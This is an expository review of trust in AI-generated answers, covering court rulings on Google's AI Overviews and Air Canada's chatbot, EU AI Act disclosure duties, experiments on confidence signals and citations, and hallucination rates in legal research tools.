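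Patients who know that AI drafted a reply may be more cautious. In a survey of 392 people in the United States, trust in chatbots' health advice was slightly positive but fell as the questions became more complex. In another survey, of more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory committee, people preferred AI-drafted replies to replies written by physicians. Telling them that AI was involved made them slightly less satisfied, even though physicians had reviewed the drafts. Neither survey tested whether patients could spot a wrong reply. None of the 23 studies in the review included patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a live pilot.

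## Court rulings on AI answers shown under a company's name

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). Nobody reads these Overviews before Google publishes them, whereas a clinician can read an AI-drafted reply before sending it.

### The Munich case

When people typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026, the Overviews for the suggested search confirmed the suspicion. One opened with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited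 was a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business of a similar kind.

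The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order that a court can make quickly, before a full trial. The injunction bars Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers had not asked for damages. The court rejected two further requests, one because the Overviews had never contained the claim in question.

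In interim proceedings the parties only have to make their facts credible. The publishers did so with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies. Google had to show that some other claims were true, such as the claim that the publishers demanded money from customers who had already paid, because these claims could seriously damage a company's reputation. Google cited complaints on review sites, but the court did not accept anonymous reviews as evidence. The court treated these claims as false because Google had not supported them, which is a different test from checking an answer against known facts.

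### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Under German case law, a search engine that only helps people find other people's pages has limited liability and has to act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. A company is directly liable for its own statements, even if it was not at fault. Content counts as the company's own statement if a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for it.

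LG München I treated the Overviews as Google's own content. Google's AI had written an answer in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, the answer connected the publishers to the other companies, which none of the cited pages did. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

Google relied on two decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which limited search engine operators' duties for autocomplete in 2013 and for search results in 2018. In the 2018 decision, the court reasoned that an operator can't investigate every page its search engine finds, and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court thought neither point applied, because Google can compare an Overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone, and people can still use the ordinary results if there is no Overview.

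The court also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some research to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the cited pages, because those owners had never made the false connection.

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but said that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It compared Overviews to newspaper front pages. German publishers can be liable for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. An Overview also makes sense on its own, and the court found nothing in the Overviews at issue to prompt readers to check. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if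 everyone distrusted them and had to open every link.

That last point shows a conflict in Google's position, because an Overview saves time mainly when people don't check it. Pew's browsing data suggest that people rarely open its sources.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The court also left room for a narrower rule, under which Google would have to check an Overview only after a complaint. Google would still have lost under this rule, because it had not checked after the publishers complained. An appeal court could therefore uphold the order without making Google liable from the moment an Overview appears. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that a second German decision on AI answers took a different approach, although both courts applied the principle that a provider is responsible for its own statements.

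Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). On 12 June, Google said it would appeal and described the case as about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026). There were no reports of an appeal decision by early December.

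### A chatbot on an airline's website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, decided a case about advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt had acted on the advice, whereas the publishers in Munich were the subject of an AI answer.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within that period. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

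To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and had carelessly given them misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

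Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal said Air Canada hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other wasn't. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

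| | Munich | *Moffatt* |
|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Companies described in the answer | A customer who acted on the answer |
| Did they have to prove that someone relied on it? | No | Yes, and that the reliance was reasonable |
| Could a reader have checked? | Yes, but had no reason to | Yes, but did not have to |
| Result | Order to stop repeating the claims | C$812.02 |

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent for generative AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have followed a script. The airline also said its contract terms protected it but never produced them. A company with a clear warning beside its chatbot, or better evidence about its terms, might get a different result. The decision also doesn't bind higher courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

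### Reasonable trust and accurate trust

The tribunal in effect found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot as much as the rest of the website. In the simple formula for perceived accuracy, this puts all the weight on the host product (w = 1). But the tribunal was judging what customers are entitled to assume, not what they usually assume. It had evidence about only one customer, whose bookings and refund request were consistent with Moffatt's account. The Munich court reasoned about an average user and cited no survey or experiment.

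A customer can have every reason to believe a company's website and still trust its chatbot too much, if the chatbot is often wrong. Conversely, a company can be liable for a single false answer from a feature that is right 99.9% of the time. Neither decision required an estimate of how often the AI was wrong, so neither can show whether people trust such features too much overall.

The decisions affect who pays when users trust a wrong AI answer. Warnings could have more effect on liability than on readers. Which? thinks it would be hard to blame GOV.UK Chat for a tax penalty because it repeatedly advises users to check official guidance. If courts generally agree, companies will have a reason to add warnings for legal protection, even where these do little to help users find errors. The Munich ruling gives companies less reason to expect that protection, since the label "Übersicht mit KI"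 ("AI Overview") and the links did not protect Google.

### Liability as a remedy

The main argument for liability is that the host can prevent errors with less effort than its users can. Google can check an Overview once, while millions of readers would each have to check it themselves. Automated checks seem feasible, since Xu and colleagues' audit used a language model to compare Overviews with their cited pages, and human reviewers almost always agreed with its verdicts. A similar check might have caught the false connection in the Munich case, because none of the cited pages contained it, but it would miss an error copied accurately from a bad source.

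The main argument against liability is that withholding an answer may be cheaper than improving it. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each Overview earns the host 1 cent and 1% of Overviews contain a serious error. For searches about companies, one such error in 5,000 leads to a claim costing €10,000. The expected cost per Overview is

0.01 × (1/5,000) × €10,000 = €0.02

The host loses money on each of these Overviews, so it has a reason to remove them, even if readers would value each one at 10 cents. It could instead keep them and cut the error rate below 0.5%, which would bring the expected cost of each one under 1 cent. Liability produces either better answers or fewer answers, depending on which option is cheaper for the host.

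Suppose that for health searches only one serious error in 500,000 leads to a claim. The expected cost is then 0.02 cents, and the host has almost no financial reason to change anything, however much harm the errors do. Health errors plausibly lead to fewer claims than false statements about companies. A publisher can find a false statement by searching for its own name, and it can afford a lawyer, while a patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was wrong. Liability could therefore make Overviews more cautious about companies without making them safer for patients.

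Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but the court said it had offered no evidence for this. The court also answered that people can manage with ordinary results, which shows that Overviews are not essential but not that losing some of them would be harmless. Even a narrow order could lead Google to remove some Overviews, because they change from one search to the next and the court noted that Google could not rule out the same claims appearing again. The safest way to comply may be to show no Overview for searches about these publishers.

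Neither case shows that liability improves answers. Google's Overviews about the publishers changed before the judgment, and Air Canada told Moffatt in February 2023, a year before the decision, that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Complaints may have been enough to prompt both responses. Liability would help most if it led companies to find errors before anyone complained, but there seems to be no research measuring whether it does.

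### Disclosure under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law also requires some companies to tell people when AI is involved. The table summarises these duties, using the European Commission's text of *Article 50* of the EU AI Act. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

| What it covers | Duty | Main exceptions |
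|---|---|---|
| AI that interacts directly with people | Provider must ensure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Provider must add a mark that software can detect | Help with standard editing, or no substantial change to the user's material |
| AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered it | Human review or editorial control, with someone responsible for publication |
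| Deepfakes | Deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered them | A lighter form of disclosure for clearly artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer must inform the people exposed to it | None beyond law enforcement |

All five duties have exceptions for certain law enforcement uses. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the software-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

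According to the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2026), the first duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It clearly covers chatbots, including those used in public services and healthcare. It does not cover AI search that retrieves information without generating any. Google's Overviews generate text, and the guidelines count a single question and reply as an interaction, so the duty could well apply to them.

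The first duty probably doesn't apply to Apple's notification summaries, because the phone's owner reads them without asking the AI anything. The second may apply, since the law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines treated AI summaries as more than standard editing. But a mark that only software can detect doesn't help someone glancing at a lock screen. One-word labels in a spreadsheet, such as "complaint", might not need a mark at all, because the Commission exempts short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols.

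The guidelines' exception for human review matters most for AI-drafted messages to patients. A reply does not need an AI notice if a person has "properly reviewed" it and is the one communicating with the recipient, so an EU patient might not learn that AI drafted their doctor's message. The exception is sensible if the review works, but in Biro and colleagues' simulation most physicians missed each error in the drafts. For published text, the Commission says a reviewer must examine the substance and not only the spelling or grammar, though a reviewer who does this can still miss an omission.

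None of the five duties requires a company to disclose how accurate its AI is. Without that information, a notice could move a user from trusting the AI too much to trusting it too little. In the earlier invented example, a user who judged the feature entirely by its host product overtrusted it by 0.08, and one who judged it purely as AI undertrusted it by 0.20. Most real changes in trust would probably be much smaller than the gap between those two users, since an AI label had at most a small effect on trust in identical text in Li and Aral's experiment.

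Article 50 would not have helped the Munich publishers either. They complained that the Overviews were false, and the Overviews already carried an AI label. The court also noted that the AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but leaves private claims to other laws. The guidelines warn that meeting the disclosure duties does not make an AI system or its output lawful.

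## Ways to show how reliable an AI answer is

One proposal is to give users a reliability signal, which shows how likely an output is to be correct. An AI label doesn't show this, so users have to guess from their experience with Google Search or Excel.

The proposal doesn't specify whether the signal would describe the model or the whole embedded feature. It should describe how reliable the feature is on the kind of task the user is doing, because the same model can be more or less accurate depending on the information it receives. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) used a single model in an experiment on choosing cars. The model was mostly right when its instructions included the correct measurements and often wrong when they didn't.

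### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | How a company produces it | Does it separate right answers from wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Writes one notice and shows it with every answer | No |
| Source links | Lists pages that the feature fetched, or finds matching pages afterwards | Only if the reader opens them |
| Confidence score | Has software estimate how likely an answer or claim is to be right | Yes, if the estimates are good |
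| Published error rate | Has people grade the feature's answers to test questions | No, but it can separate safe tasks from risky ones |
| Declining to answer | Withholds answers when confidence is low or no suitable source turns up | Yes, if the feature declines the right questions |

General warnings, like GOV.UK Chat's introductory messages and Apple's italics, are easy to produce but look the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Microsoft's help page for Excel's COPILOT function was more useful because it listed tasks to avoid using it for.

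The source links in an AI answer may lead to pages that weren't used to write it. A company can have the model write the answer first and then search for pages that resemble it. Those pages may still be good, and readers can use them to check the answer.

Confidence scores often start from the model's own probabilities. As it writes, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of the two replies. A company can also ask the model how sure it is, but Steyvers and colleagues report that this has been less accurate than using the probabilities.

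A second model can also do the judging. *HoT* (2025), which introduces a way for models to highlight the facts behind their answers, tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The judge gave a low confidence rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. If 90% of a feature's answers were right, and every answer had the same number of highlights, about four in five low ratings would be false alarms on right answers.

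### Checking the scores themselves

Researchers commonly measure how far confidence scores are from the truth with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bands by confidence, compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, giving bigger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Suppose a feature gives 100 answers, with confidence scores that fall into two bands:

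| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Low | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

ECE = (60/100 × 0.05) + (40/100 × 0.15) = 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09

In this example the scores are too high in both bands, so a user who believed them would overtrust the feature by 0.09 on average. ECE doesn't always match the calibration gap like this. If the low band had an average confidence of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0.60, ECE would still be 0.09, but the user would undertrust the feature by 0.03 on average, because the errors in the two bands would partly cancel.

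A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. The feature in the table is right 72 times out of 100, so it could get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence of 0.72.

### Answering more questions or being right more often

The company could use the same scores to decide when the feature should stay silent.

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Accuracy of the answers given |
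|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72% |
| Answer only in the high band | 54 | 6 | 40 | 90% |

Declining to answer questions in the low band avoids 22 wrong answers and loses 18 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, answering the low band adds 18 − 22c points, which is positive only if c is below about 0.82. The feature should therefore answer a pub quiz question, where c might be 0.5, but decline a question about a drug dose, where c might be 5 or much more.

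Scoring a refusal as zero may be too harsh for an embedded feature. When Google shows no AI Overview, the user still has the ordinary results, and when an iPhone doesn't summarise a stack of alerts, the user can still read them. A stand-alone chatbot that declines may leave the user with nothing, so it is more reasonable for embedded features to decline often.

### Lowering trust in everything, or only in the errors

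A signal can make people more sceptical without making them better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a feature is right 90 times in 100, and its users accept 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. A frightening notice that cut acceptance of both to 70% would make them reject 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. A better signal might cut acceptance to 85% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. Users would then reject, on average, 4.5 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones than they did without a signal.

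Source links seem to raise trust more than they help people find errors. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to get zero, one or five citations per answer. For some people, the citations were pages from a Google search for the answer, and for others they were random pages from other participants' questions.

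Citations raised people's trust in an answer even when they were random, though relevant citations raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and hovering the mouse over a citation number to see a web address was enough to count as checking.

When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73). A glance at an irrelevant address may have been enough to cancel the benefit of citations. But people chose which citations to check, so they may have already distrusted those answers. Ding and colleagues also didn't grade the answers, so the extra trust from relevant citations may have been deserved.

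Highlighting doubtful details did more to help people with errors. In the second of two experiments, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. For the third pair, the tool often gave the cargo space with the back seats up instead of down. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green.

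| Version | Chose the right car in the third pair | Average rating of the tool's reliability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

All three groups did well on the first two pairs, where the tool was mostly right. The differences in how reliable they found the tool could be due to chance. So the highlighting improved decisions on the hard question without clearly lowering trust in the tool, whereas Li and Aral's highlighting lowered trust in the answers.

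To see how this happened, the researchers looked at the search records of people whose first search asked for the whole comparison at once. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 searched again in a meaningful way, both when the tool was right and when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. The red marks led people to do their extra searching mostly when the tool was wrong.

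The experiment favored highlighting more than real use would, because the researchers set the model up to give the correct measurements on every search except the first one for the third pair. Anyone who searched again was therefore likely to find the right figure. The researchers also used GPT-3, which was already old when *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) first reported the results, because they couldn't access GPT-3.5's probabilities. More than 40% of the people who saw highlighting still chose the wrong car.

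### Putting doubt into words

A feature can use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" instead of colours. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In two of those three groups, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt, in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

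When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and they got more questions right. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers assigned the doubt at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. If the phrase had only made people disagree more often, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. More likely, it prompted some of them to look the question up. That works well when half the answers are wrong. But if a feature is right 95% of the time and expresses doubt at random, people would check 19 right answers for every wrong one, and they might soon stop checking.

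The wording used to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Replacing "pretty" with "fairly" might therefore change what people do even when the model's confidence stays the same. Microsoft includes first-person expressions of doubt in its guidance for designers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

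Steyvers and colleagues tried matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. They showed 179 people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was. They then kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

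But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. In contrast, Spatharioti's car buyers could search again, and Kim's participants could look things up. A signal of doubt seems to improve decisions mainly when people can check another source, which is easier from a search engine than from a phone notification. The subset was also a simulation, since nobody used an assistant whose words consistently matched its confidence.

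### Newer experiments

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer experiments are less encouraging, though they don't test signals on the latest models either. The largest, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), ran in June 2025 and used scripted answers. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw no signal, and others saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage or a phrase about how well sources agreed. The confidence level shown was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

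Among people who saw a confidence signal, those shown a high one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown a low one rated it at 3.62. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same size. The signal was arbitrary, but it affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect. Even the wrong answers, which included a starting dose five times too high, had an average rating of 3.6.

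After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect. Trust also fell further among people who had seen a high confidence level than among those who had seen a low one. A company that shows inflated confidence scores may therefore lose more trust than one that shows none, at least when users find out about the errors. Participants each judged one static screenshot, so they couldn't open a source or learn from experience how reliable the scores were.

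Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". For that person, a label reading "85% confident" could be worse than no label. Most interviewees said they preferred percentages to words, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust may have been appropriate, since many of the answers were wrong.

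*Trust Me on This* (2026) tested explanations alongside answers from retrieval-augmented generation. Participants' trust didn't always match the quality of the answers, and some ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

An older result looks more hopeful but may be misleading. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that six ways of showing scores for factual accuracy all raised trust on average. Trust rose among people who initially doubted the answer and fell among those who believed it. The scores may have corrected both groups, but some of the change may have had nothing to do with them, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time anyway.

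### Legal research tools and their error rates

Lawyers have long relied on the databases Westlaw and Lexis to find court decisions. When the owners, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, added generative AI, they promised lawyers a solution to the problem of invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Neither company published test results to support these claims, so lawyers had little besides the promises and the databases' reputation by which to judge the tools.

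Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked three of these tools more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so the term covers more than invented content. An answer was incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct facts without citations. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

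| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinations among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | at most 23% | about 17% | more than 60% | more than 40% |

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, which hallucinated on 43% of the questions. But they still hallucinated often enough that a lawyer who trusted the AI as much as the database behind it would have trusted it far too much.

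Thomson Reuters's AI tools for Westlaw and Practical Law had very different overall hallucination rates. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Its complete answers were wrong about twice as often as those from Lexis+ AI. Frequent refusals make a tool's remaining answers more reliable only if it refuses the questions it would have got wrong. A published hallucination rate can therefore mislead unless the company also publishes how often the tool fails to answer.

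A narrowly worded promise can also mislead. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX, quotes an example from the study. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case and attributed it to that judge. The answer was false, but it was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense because the citation led to a real decision.

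Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, and it offered to work on a benchmark with Stanford, where several of the researchers were based. According to a blog that LLRX quotes, the study's first version had flaws and was limited by restricted access to the tools, but the companies relied on data they hadn't made public. Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to find weaknesses, so the tools may do better on a lawyer's ordinary questions, which is a stronger reason for caution.

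The results are also old. The researchers finished testing in April 2024, and both companies have released new products since, including LexisNexis's Protégé and a new version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in 2025. The 17% and 33% therefore can't be treated as error rates for the tools lawyers use now. But in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases it cited were all real. One brief doesn't show how often this happens, but the error resembles those in the 2024 tests.

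In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI collected answers to 200 US legal questions for *VLAIR*, a newer test that did not include the market leaders. It compared ChatGPT with three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). On the questions they answered, the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid sources. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

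The lawyers' score matters because an error rate means little without a comparison. A lawyer who learned only that ChatGPT was wrong a fifth of the time might avoid it, even if colleagues make at least as many mistakes.

Scores also varied by task. They were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score didn't fall. A tool's overall score is therefore of little use to a lawyer comparing the laws of several states.

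Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. If companies withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will make legal AI overall look better than it is. The scores also leave out Westlaw and Lexis, the products where trust carried over from a familiar database is most likely to matter.

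### Signals compared with the alternatives

The objection that people ignore signals applies most to signals that require a click. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people glanced at the web address for fewer than one in ten of the answers with citations. Red highlighting on a figure avoids this problem because people see it while they read the answer. It also marks the part to check, unlike a score for the whole answer.

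Misreading is harder to prevent. A company could replace "85% confident" with "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong", so that users wouldn't think the AI had already checked the answer. But the company has to know that the figure is accurate and keep it accurate as the product changes.

That upkeep is expensive. In Vals AI's test, at least two lawyers or law librarians assessed each response, so 200 questions and five sets of responses required about 2,000 assessments. Those results can soon be out of date, since Magesh and colleagues noticed that the responses of the tools they were testing changed during the tests. Measuring rare errors is even more expensive because it takes more questions. If a feature makes one serious mistake per 1,000 answers, a 200-question test has about an 82% chance of finding none. Companies with millions of users can afford larger tests, but they have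 little reason to publish a bad result unless customers or regulators demand it.

Improving accuracy should usually come before adding reliability signals, because it also protects people who ignore the signals. But as errors become rarer, a larger share of warnings are false alarms, which makes the remaining errors harder to flag. Higher accuracy may also make users less watchful, as Biro and colleagues suggested for physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies.

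Leaving out the AI feature removes its benefits as well as its errors. In the first of Spatharioti and colleagues' experiments, 90 people used either AI search or ordinary search to choose between cars. On four easy pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, but people using AI took about half as long (1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4). On the fifth pair, where the AI tended to be wrong, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

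The researchers could have avoided most of that loss by showing the AI answer for the first four pairs and only ordinary results for the fifth, because they had run automated tests beforehand and knew which pair would cause trouble. A company with error rates for each task could do the same, even without publishing them, and users wouldn't have to notice or understand anything. This works only for errors the company can predict. Leaving the feature out is probably the better choice when the company can't predict the errors, a wrong answer could do serious harm, and users have no quick way to check.
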